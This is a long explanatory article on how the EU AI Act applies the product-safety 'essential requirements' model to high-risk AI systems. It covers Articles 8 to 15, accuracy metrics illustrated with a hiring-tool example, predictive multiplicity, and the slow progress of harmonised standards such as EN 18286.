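# Essential requirements in the EU AI Act: how product-safety law governs high-risk AI

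## What an essential requirement is

An essential requirement is a binding duty in European Union (EU) product law that sets what a product must achieve but lets the maker choose how. EU laws on toys, lifts and machinery work this way. Lawmakers set the goal, and private European standards bodies write technical standards that makers may follow. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, applies the same method to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its Articles 8 to 15 set broad duties on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the supporting standards.

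Article 3 of the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template for product laws, sets the general rule. A law that protects public interests such as health and safety must contain only the essential requirements that fix the level of protection, and it "shall express those requirements in terms of the results to be achieved". The law may include detailed specifications only where essential requirements are impossible or inappropriate.

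Article 3 also ties the requirements to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. A product that meets such a standard can have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The maker must remain free to reach the same level of protection by other means.

Under recital 11 of the Decision (European Union, 2008), essential requirements should be worded precisely enough to create legally binding obligations. An assessor should be able to apply them even where no harmonised standard exists or the manufacturer has chosen not to use one.

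The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) sets out the current doctrine, though only as guidance, because the Court of Justice has the final say on what EU law means. Under this doctrine, essential requirements name a result that the product must achieve or a hazard that the maker must control, and leave the choice of technical solution to the maker. Some start from a hazard, such as flammability or radioactivity. Others concern the product's design or performance, or state the objective of protection. Assessors judge a product by the technical know-how available when it goes on the market, so lawmakers need not keep amending the text as technology changes.

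A harmonised standard is voluntary and far more detailed than the essential requirement it supports. It may contain test methods, measurements and sometimes numerical limits, but it offers only one way of meeting the requirement and never replaces it. A common specification serves a similar technical purpose, but the Commission adopts it directly. The European Union's new toy-safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), allows common specifications only as an exceptional fallback when standardisation is blocked or late.

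A purely procedural duty concerns the maker's conduct rather than the product's properties. The European Union's Toy Safety Directive, *Directive 2009/48/EC* (2009), for example, requires makers to keep a toy's technical documentation for ten years. A toy can be safe even if its maker breaks this rule. The distinction is not always sharp, because the European Commission accepts that an essential requirement may concern the manufacturing process or the instructions for use. This matters for the AI Act because several of the duties in Articles 8 to 15 concern what a company does as much as how its system performs.

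### Why the EU stopped writing the detail into law

Earlier EU product laws followed what officials now call the Old Approach, in which long texts set out every technical and administrative requirement. The European Commission attributes this to national authorities not trusting businesses to be rigorous about health and safety. In some sectors, such as measuring instruments, public authorities even issued the certificates of conformity. Until 1986 such laws also needed unanimous approval, which made them very slow and awkward to adopt. Meanwhile, member states kept producing their own technical rules. A 1983 directive tried to limit this by requiring them to notify drafts and wait three months before adopting them, or longer if anyone objected.

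German law set a minimum alcohol content that kept Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur, off the German market. In a 1979 case over that rule, the Court of Justice ruled that goods lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. A state could keep them out only to protect a legitimate public interest, and only by proportionate means.

The judgment is famous for this principle of mutual recognition, but the European Commission also credits it with influencing how the EU drafts its own laws. If a product can be kept out only for failing to meet essential requirements, common EU rules need not cover anything else. The ruling also required national authorities to show that a product fell short, but gave them no way to trust goods they had not checked. That gap later led to a policy on conformity assessment, the checking of products against the requirements.

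On 7 May 1985 the Council of Ministers, where national governments sit, turned this reasoning into a legislative technique with its resolution on a "new approach". The resolution limited harmonisation to essential requirements, preferably about performance or function, and left technical specifications to voluntary standards. Some 27 directives followed this model. The older technique had produced about 700 directives for industrial products, but each new directive covered a wide class of hazards, so a single text applied to a whole industry.

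According to the European Commission, the technique works only where lawmakers can separate essential requirements from technical specifications, where the products are similar enough to share requirements, and where the product area or its hazards are suited to standardisation. These conditions are hard to meet for AI because one list of requirements has to cover both credit scoring and medical devices.

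Experience with the first directives soon showed that requirements and standards did not by themselves make member states trust one another's products. The Council added common procedures for conformity assessment in 1989 and 1990. In July 2008 the EU gathered the pieces into the New Legislative Framework, which consists of a regulation and the Decision that contains Article 3. The regulation applies directly, and it governs the CE marking and the accreditation of the bodies that test and certify products. (Its rules on market surveillance have since moved to a separate regulation of 2019.)

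The Decision has a weaker legal status. It binds nobody directly, and amounts to a political commitment by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission to follow the template when they write product laws. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, lawmakers may depart from the template where a sector's particular features call for it, but any departure "should be justified". A product law that departs from Article 3 is therefore not invalid for that reason alone.

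### From requirement to market

A manufacturer first analyses the product's risks, works out which laws and essential requirements apply to it, and records the analysis in the technical documentation. A manufacturer that follows a standard must still do this, because the standard may not cover every risk of the product.

The maker then chooses technical solutions. The most convenient is a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, because a standard brings the presumption of conformity only after that publication. A maker who uses part of a standard gets the presumption for that part and must account for the rest in the documentation.

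The next step is conformity assessment, for which the European Commission describes a range of procedures, called modules. Lawmakers choose among them according to the product's risk and complexity. The modules range from the maker checking its own production to full quality assurance combined with an examination of the design. The latter involves a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the work.

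If the product passes, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, takes legal responsibility for the product and affixes the CE marking. The CE marking on a toy or a charger is therefore the maker's own statement that the product meets the EU rules that require the mark, and does not prove that an outside body has examined it. Once the product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the documents, order corrections and have the product withdrawn or recalled. The Commission calls the whole sequence a "quality chain" and warns that one weak element puts all of it at stake. The warning is plausible because the system so often lets makers assess their own products.

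### An example: small parts in toys

The European Union's Toy Safety Directive sets safety requirements at two levels. Article 10 contains a general requirement that toys must not endanger users or others when children use them as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". Annex II adds particular requirements. For example, toys clearly intended for children under 36 months, and any detachable parts, must be too large for a child to swallow or inhale.

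That requirement sets a result but gives no measurement. Toy makers can find the measurement in EN 71-1, the harmonised standard on the mechanical and physical properties of toys, which uses a small metal cylinder about as wide as a young child's throat. Compliance Gate's *Small Parts Regulations and Warnings in the European Union*, which relies on the Finnish safety agency Tukes, lists the cylinder as 57.1 mm high and 31.77 mm in diameter. The tester drops in the toy, its removable parts and any pieces that break off. According to the Belgian research centre Centexbel, an object counts as a small part if it fits inside in any orientation without compression, and a toy for children under three fails if it is, has or sheds such a part.

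Canada addresses the same danger by specifying a cylinder of this kind in the law itself. Under its *Toys Regulations* (2011), the cylinder has an inner diameter of 31.7 mm and a floor that slopes at 45 degrees, so that the depth runs from 25.4 mm to 57.1 mm. The Canadian government has to amend a regulation to change a dimension, whereas the European standards body can revise EN 71-1 while the requirement in the Directive stays the same.

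The toy safety standard EN 71-1 is legally voluntary, although Centexbel calls it mandatory. The mistake is understandable, because a maker that doesn't follow the standard faces a slower procedure involving an outside body. A company that has applied published harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements may assess the toy itself, under the procedure known as internal production control. A company may show in another way that its toy cannot choke a child, but Article 19 of the EU's toy safety directive then requires it to submit the toy to a notified body for an "EC-type examination". The notified body evaluates the maker's hazard analysis and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, which must be reviewed at least every five years. The same procedure applies where no suitable standard exists, where the Commission has published the standard with a restriction, or where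 the maker thinks the toy needs an outside check.

Even if a toy passes the cylinder test, the maker must still analyse its chemical, electrical, flammability and other hazards. The general safety requirement also covers dangers that no specific rule addresses. The European Union kept this combination of general and specific requirements in the 2025 regulation that replaces the Directive, explaining that toys with unforeseen hazards may exist or appear later.

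### How the AI Act adopts the template

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 on the product-law model, which lawmakers kept through three years of negotiation. One reason, according to *Recital 9* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated online copy of the adopted text, was that they wanted rules for high-risk systems to be consistent with the New Legislative Framework and apply across sectors. Recitals 46 and 47, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 6 AI Act*, give a practical reason. AI is increasingly built into products that EU law already regulates, such as robots and diagnostic devices, and several EU laws can apply to one product at once. A company that builds such a product should be able to comply with all of them together, without needless administrative cost.

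Not all of the Act follows the template. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American’s Guide to the EU AI Act*, find the product-safety regime at its core, but they note that the provisions on general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers added later in the drafting, depart from it. The template governs the high-risk class, and a system can enter that class by two routes. (The description here follows the Act as adopted in 2024; an amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the high-risk rules.)

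One way an AI system can be high-risk is through Annex I, which lists existing product laws on machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and other goods. Under Article 6(1), the system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws, or is itself such a product, and if that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. A toy maker who applies harmonised standards can sometimes avoid assessment by a notified body, as with the small-parts test. Under the EU's new toy regulation, the maker's choice of procedure should not affect whether an AI-controlled toy is classed as high-risk.

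An AI system can also be classed as high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as exam grading, recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Many of these systems are software with no physical product around them, and the potential harm is often to a person's rights or livelihood. An Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming documents. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

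Classification by this route depends on the system's intended purpose, a basic concept in product law. The AI Act defines it as the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider, roughly the counterpart of the manufacturer, is whoever develops an AI system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. If two companies sold near-identical text-analysis software, one for tidying up meeting notes and the other for ranking job applicants, only the second would be selling a high-risk system.

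The Act does not call Articles 8 to 15 "essential requirements". Their section is headed "Requirements for high-risk AI systems", and recital 46 refers to "certain mandatory requirements". The term comes from commentators, including Smith, whose *What are Essential Requirements?* places them in the same pattern as the rules for machinery and medical devices. The usage is reasonable, because the EU's medical device regulation also has its own term, "general safety and performance requirements", and the European Commission treats harmonised standards as working in the same way there. The name matters less than whether the duties are worded as results and whether an assessor could apply them to a real system without a standard.

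## What Articles 8 to 15 require, and how much they leave open

Some of the duties in Articles 8 to 15 require a result, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, while many others require the provider to run a process or keep a record. Lawmakers adjusted the wording in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the text of the Act. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

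### The articles in order

Article 8 sets out how to apply Articles 9 to 15. A system must meet them in light of its intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI. An error rate that is tolerable in one use may therefore be unlawful in another, and providers have to keep up as better methods become established. Article 8 is not itself an essential requirement, because it doesn't add a result that systems must achieve.

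Article 9 requires the provider to maintain a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. One foreseeable misuse would be a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading any applications. According to the European Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 9*, the provider must first remove or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", then control those it cannot remove. It must also inform the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) and, where appropriate, train it. Testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

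Almost all of Article 9 prescribes a process. The exception is paragraph 5, which requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The process duty has a precedent in the EU's medical device regulation, which also lists a risk management system among its general safety and performance requirements.

Article 10 applies in full to systems whose developers train models with data. The data sets must be relevant to the intended purpose, represent the people or cases concerned well enough, and be as complete and free of errors as possible. They must also suit the place and setting where the deployer will use the system. These requirements set results for the data rather than for the finished system. The rest of the article mostly prescribes practices. Providers must track where data came from, state what they assume the data measure, look for harmful biases, and take steps against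 them.

To find such biases, a provider may need sensitive data, for example on applicants' ethnicity or health. Article 10(5) used to permit this under strict conditions, but the Omnibus deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and other AI systems and models. Providers may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Article 10(1) still refers to these conditions, so they continue to bind a provider that uses such data.

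Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The documentation must show that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess this, including at least the items listed in Annex IV. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Omnibus extended to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. Article 11 imposes a duty to keep a record, like the rule that toy makers keep their files for ten years, and does not fit the definition of an essential requirement.

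Article 12 requires the system itself to be technically able to log events automatically. The logs should help people trace dangerous situations and monitor the system after sale. An assessor can check for a logging function by running the system, but the article lists the exact events to record only for remote biometric identification. Article 12 fits the definition of an essential requirement only in part, because it fixes a technical means, logging, for the broader goal of traceability.

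Article 13 begins by stating the required result, a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It then gives a long list of what the instructions for use must contain, from the provider's contact details to known circumstances that may create risks. EU doctrine allows essential requirements to cover instructions for use, so the list departs less from the usual form of such requirements than it appears to.

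Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), override the output and stop the system. The article specifies a result that depends on the overseer as well as the software. An assessor who tests only the software can confirm that a stop button works, but can't establish whether a tired caseworker would press it.

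Article 15 comes closest to a classic essential requirement. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, and guard against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data. Under a rule the Omnibus added to Article 42, a system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. There is no equivalent rule for accuracy, and the Act gives no figure for it.

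### Results, processes and records

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the 2024 wording of Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate duties. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the duties by whether they mainly address a risk specific to AI, prescribe a process or require a document.

| Article | Duties | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
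|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 Logs | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

These categories do not exactly match the distinction between results and processes. The AI-risk column includes 11 duties from Article 10, but only a handful of that article's duties state a result for the data. Conversely, the raters counted logging as a process, although it is a capability of the system. The raters all came from one institution and agreed least often about the AI-risk category, and the count includes Article 10(5), which has since been deleted. Still, results are a minority under any plausible sorting. Adding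 all seven process duties in Article 12 to the AI-risk column would bring it to only 34 of the 87 duties.

Schnitzer and colleagues infer that lawmakers deliberately left it to providers to identify most risks. For example, the articles do not explicitly mention distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use come to differ from its training data. A provider must still address it under Article 9 if it is a foreseeable risk.

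EU lawmakers evidently consider this mixture suitable for essential requirements. Under the Omnibus, Articles 8 to 15 no longer apply directly to machinery, but the Commission must reflect their relevant content in Annex III of the machinery regulation, which lists that law's essential health and safety requirements.

An inspector can check most process and record duties by reading files and interviewing staff. An outdated technical file is a breach even if the system works well. Because a system with an immaculate file can still work badly, checking a result means testing the system or examining the provider's own tests, and then deciding how good is good enough. Under the EU's 2008 template, assessors should be able to do this without a harmonised standard, but the words "acceptable" and "appropriate" make that difficult.

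### When is the remaining risk "acceptable"?

Article 9(5) contains no scale of risk and does not name who should judge the risk. In practice the provider judges first, and a notified body or market surveillance authority may later disagree.

*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) proposes a test from safety engineering called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". ALARP divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable whatever the benefit, and those in the bottom band are too small to need much attention. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if the responsible company keeps reducing them until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The article places the AI practices that the Act bans in the top band and high-risk systems in the middle one.

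The test changes with technology, because a risk that nobody can reduce today may be easy to reduce in three years. The article gives the example of an AI system that balances the load on an electricity grid and could still cause an outage under very rare conditions. The provider probably cannot call that risk acceptable if operators of similar systems elsewhere have solved the problem, but it might argue that the risk is acceptable for now if nobody knows how to solve it.

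Under this reading, an assessor can demand that a provider compare its measures with those of competent peers and give reasons for each measure it rejected. The reading's weak point is that Article 9 requires design measures to go as far as is "technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. (The Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter, with "as far as possible".) To take cost into account, the reading relies on the "appropriate balance" that Article 9(4) requires among measures, and on a recital that calls for proportionate ones. A court could accept this argument, or it could hold that a provider must take any feasible design measure, however expensive.

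The state of the art also cannot settle every case. The article accepts that a provider should not deploy a system if the best available measures leave its risk unacceptable, so someone must still decide whether the unsolved outage risk is acceptable. Harm to rights is even harder to judge because it has no natural unit to compare with cost. The article suggests that remaining bias is unacceptable if it produces systematic discrimination. That sets a minimum standard, but gives little guidance on, for example, how much intrusion into privacy is tolerable.

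### What level of accuracy is "appropriate"?

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that are correct. The Commission used the word more broadly in its request for standards, to mean a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed".

The narrower measure can mislead badly. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well across the whole population by always answering "no melanoma". The researchers identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score to accept. They argue that each choice involves a judgement about which errors and harms matter most.

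The Act regulates the choice of performance metrics mainly through documentation. Under Annex IV, the provider must explain why its metrics are appropriate and report accuracy for the persons or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe a metric for a given use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming harmonised standards to focus on procedure as well. The right performance threshold also depends on the system's role. In their example, a tool that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a family doctor might not need to.

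### An illustrative example: screening 1,000 job applicants

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. One tool rejects everyone. Another finds 80 of the suitable applicants and wrongly passes 90 of the other 900. The second tool scores each applicant, so its provider could lower the pass mark. It would then find 95 suitable applicants but wrongly pass 300 unsuitable ones.

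| | Reject everyone | Screening tool | Tool with lower pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all decisions that are correct | 90% | 89% | 69.5% |
| Recall: share of suitable applicants who pass | 0% | 80% | 95% |
| Precision: share of those passed who are suitable | none passed | 47% | 24% |

The tool that never selects anyone has the highest statistical accuracy, but the Act does not allow it because it cannot perform the task of selecting candidates. The choice between the other two tools is much harder to settle from the text.

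Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. If rejecting a suitable person is *w* times as bad as passing an unsuitable one, rejecting everyone gives a weighted error total of 100*w*, and the screening tool gives 20*w* + 90. The tool is therefore better if *w* exceeds 1.125. Lowering its pass mark changes the total to 5*w* + 300, which is an improvement only if *w* exceeds 14. The Act does not supply a value for *w*, which is a judgement about how an applicant's lost chance compares with an employer's wasted interview. Article 9 requires the provider to choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards, but it does not specify which ones to choose.

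A tool's accuracy score also depends on the test data. On a test set of 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable people, the same screening tool with its original pass mark would score 85%, and rejecting everyone would score only 50%. Whether a test set resembles the real applicants is largely a factual question, and Article 10 pushes the provider towards a realistic test set. The definition of "suitable" is less factual. A provider could base it on past hiring decisions, which may reflect old prejudices, or on later job performance, which exists only for people who got the job.

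An overall score can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 20 of the 100 suitable applicants are over 50, and the tool finds 8 of them and 72 of the 80 younger applicants. Recall is 40% for the older group and 90% for the younger, but still 80% overall. The documentation required by Annex IV should show this gap if the provider reports results by age. Discrimination law may forbid the gap, but the AI Act sets no maximum.

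### Equally accurate tools, different people

Even after the provider has settled all of this, which applicants pass can still depend on chance. Two tools could each pass 80 of the 100 suitable applicants and miss a different 20. The outcome for 40 suitable people would then depend on which tool the employer happened to buy.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, study this phenomenon, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For each person they calculate a conflict ratio across a set of models with similar overall performance:

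conflict ratio = (number of models in the minority) / (number of models)

If 150 of 200 models reject an applicant and 50 pass her, the ratio is 0.25. It is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly.

In one experiment, researchers trained simple decision trees on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. With 500 models, about 48% of cases received conflicting predictions. An exhaustive search that found more than two million models raised this only to 52%, so a provider can detect most of the conflict with fairly little computation. Varying the training data is important, however. In a test on artificial data, 200 models trained on different resamples came much closer to the true conflict ratios than 10,000 models trained on identical data.

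The 48% counts every case in which even one model disagreed with the rest, and the set included models up to five percentage points below the best on a score that combined accuracy with simplicity. The figure therefore does not mean that the models were evenly split on nearly half the predictions. The conflict ratio is more informative because it distinguishes one model disagreeing from an even split.

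Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act already calls for attention to individuals, since Annex IV and Article 13 refer to performance for "specific persons". The full phrase in Annex IV is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could reply that figures for groups are enough. Because a provider cannot know in advance who will apply for a job, Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that providers give deployers a tool for calculating the ratio for each applicant, and that deployers involve a person in the decision when the ratio is high. They acknowledge that this goes beyond deployers' current duties. It would help catch arbitrary decisions but not errors that the models share. For example, 200 models trained on the same prejudiced hiring records may all reject a suitable applicant.

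## How a standard comes to count as compliance

Following a technical standard gives a provider no legal advantage under the AI Act until the Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal. Before that, the Commission has to request the standard, the standards bodies have to draft it and submit it to their national members, and the Commission has to assess the result. By late October 2026, only one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had completed this process. It mainly concerns how a company organises its work, so providers still had no standard to rely on for most of Articles 8 to 15.

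### The request

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, in standardisation request M/593. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the drafters had to start writing standards for requirements that lawmakers could change. The standards were due in April 2025, but in September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) repealed the first request and replaced it with M/613, which matches the final text of the Act. It set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

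In M/613, the Commission asks for standards in ten areas. Eight correspond to the duties in Articles 9 to 15, which the Commission does call "essential requirements" here. The other two are quality management and conformity assessment. There is no separate standard for documentation under Article 11, and the Commission told the drafters to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

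The Commission also told the drafters what the standards should contain. A specification may concern a technology, a process or a method. A standard must include, "where applicable", testing procedures and criteria that an assessor can verify objectively. The "state of the art" means what practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. A provider that follows the standards would therefore not have to adopt every new technique for detecting bias as soon as researchers publish it.

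On accuracy, the instructions leave a lot to providers. The standard must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics. It should set out metrics and levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified". CEN and CENELEC could probably follow these instructions without deciding how many suitable applicants a hiring tool may miss.

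The drafters may borrow from international standards, but only those compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. This limits how much existing work they can reuse, because a standard written to help a company manage its own business risks may do little to protect the people its system affects.

### Drafting and voting

JTC 21, a joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. The national standards bodies that belong to the two organisations comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry. The committee then revises the text, and the members normally vote again on the final version. If they approve it, each member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

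In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to deliver the AI standards by the last quarter of 2026. One measure allows CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual second vote. One objection is that this weakens consensus, because a national body may vote for a draft on the understanding that the committee will fix certain problems, and without a second vote it cannot reject the text if the committee doesn't fix them. The objection is stronger for AI standards than for ordinary industrial ones, because AI standards will influence how much bias or error companies treat as acceptable.

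The draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025. It still had a second, formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.

### Citation and the presumption

The Commission then checks whether the standard fulfils the request and satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover. If so, it adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. For EN 18286 this was Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October 2026, about three months after the standard was adopted.

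Citation triggers the presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) of the AI Act, but only "to the extent" that the standard covers the Act's requirements. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes manufacturers that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". That is usually the effect, but the presumption can fail. Article 79 provides for cases where authorities find a system non-compliant because the standard itself has shortcomings.

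A provider has to read an annex at the back of the standard, which the Commission's request calls Annex Z, to find out how far the presumption of conformity extends. The annex must match the standard's clauses to the Act's provisions and list any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out or covers only in part. A standard may not claim to cover a requirement if its clause on that requirement merely refers the reader to another standard. Where a standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

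### What EN 18286 covers

A quality management system is the set of policies and procedures through which a company controls its work. Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one, with procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and record-keeping, and a clear statement of which managers and staff are accountable for what. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17".

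The same announcement's claim that the standard "changes everything" is hard to accept. If the seller of a hiring tool follows EN 18286 in full, it will have a written procedure for testing the tool and someone responsible for carrying it out. It will still have to show by other means that the tool's accuracy is appropriate, that its data are representative and that recruiters can oversee it effectively.

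ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, is also enthusiastic, noting in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that EN 18286 addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A company's quality system must deal with all four, but a standard can address a subject without covering the legal requirement on it. The Commission asked for separate standards on each of the four. Of Articles 8 to 15, EN 18286 is best placed to cover Article 11, on documentation.

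For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, so on a literal reading there is no presumption for the article that the first cited standard was written to support. However, the Digital Omnibus on AI added a paragraph to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption of conformity with both sections. Lawmakers evidently assume that the presumption covers Article 17, but they did not amend the sentence that creates it.

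### The standards still missing

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, describes all the other standards as still under development. Three of them, all from CEN-CENELEC, had been published as drafts by the summer: *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to enquiry in May; *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging; and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity.

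| Area in the request | Article of the Act | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Draft, prEN 18228 |
| Data sets | 10 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | Draft, prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | In development |
| Robustness | 15(4) | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Draft, prEN 18282 |
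| Quality management | 17 | Cited: EN 18286:2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

EN 18286 took 349 days to go from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard between mid-April and mid-May 2027. Skipping the second vote could bring that forward, while a contentious enquiry could push it back. The estimated dates fall after the request expires in February, so the Commission may well have to extend the request or replace it again.

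### Why lawmakers moved the dates

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council gave the late standards as one reason in its recitals. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act needs. Lawmakers concluded that keeping to the original dates would raise compliance costs more than they could justify.

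The new dates are fixed, so Article 15 will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 even if the accuracy standard is still missing. Under the recitals, the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time", but the duties are not conditional on those measures. On the estimate above, providers would have about seven months between the citation of the risk management standard and the date Article 9 begins to apply to Annex III systems. They would probably have less time with standards that had not reached enquiry by the summer of 2026.

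Postponement also gives companies longer to use an exemption in Article 111. A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus's recitals, one unit lawfully sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting Articles 8 to 15, if it made no significant design changes. The exemption is less attractive for software that needs frequent improvement. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

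### Complying without a standard

If a provider does not follow a harmonised standard, Annex IV of the Act requires its technical documentation to describe in detail how it met each requirement and to list any other standards or specifications it used. The provider can cite ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and an inspector may find this useful evidence. But following it gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited it as a harmonised standard under the Act. Following a draft from JTC 21 gives no presumption either, and the committee may still change the draft.

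Codes of practice, which the Act uses for general-purpose AI models and for labelling AI-generated content, do not bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission presents the code for general-purpose models as a compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research points out that only the standards bring that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for these models.

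The Commission could fill the gap itself by adopting common specifications under Article 41, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It can adopt them only if two conditions are met. First, its request for a standard must have failed in one of four ways: no standards body accepted it, the standards are late, they do not comply with the request, or they do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must not have cited a harmonised standard that covers the requirement, or expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

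Two missed deadlines appear to satisfy the first condition. The second is harder to judge, because the Act does not define a "reasonable period" and a draft already at enquiry suggests that a citation is coming. The case for common specifications is therefore stronger for subjects without a published draft. A provider may depart from a common specification but must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specification or the part that overlaps.

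### Who checks the system

A missing standard can also affect who carries out the conformity assessment. Article 43 treats three groups of systems differently.

For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and exam grading, the provider assesses its own system, without a notified body, whether or not standards exist. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and uses its technical documentation to assess the AI system against Articles 8 to 15. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

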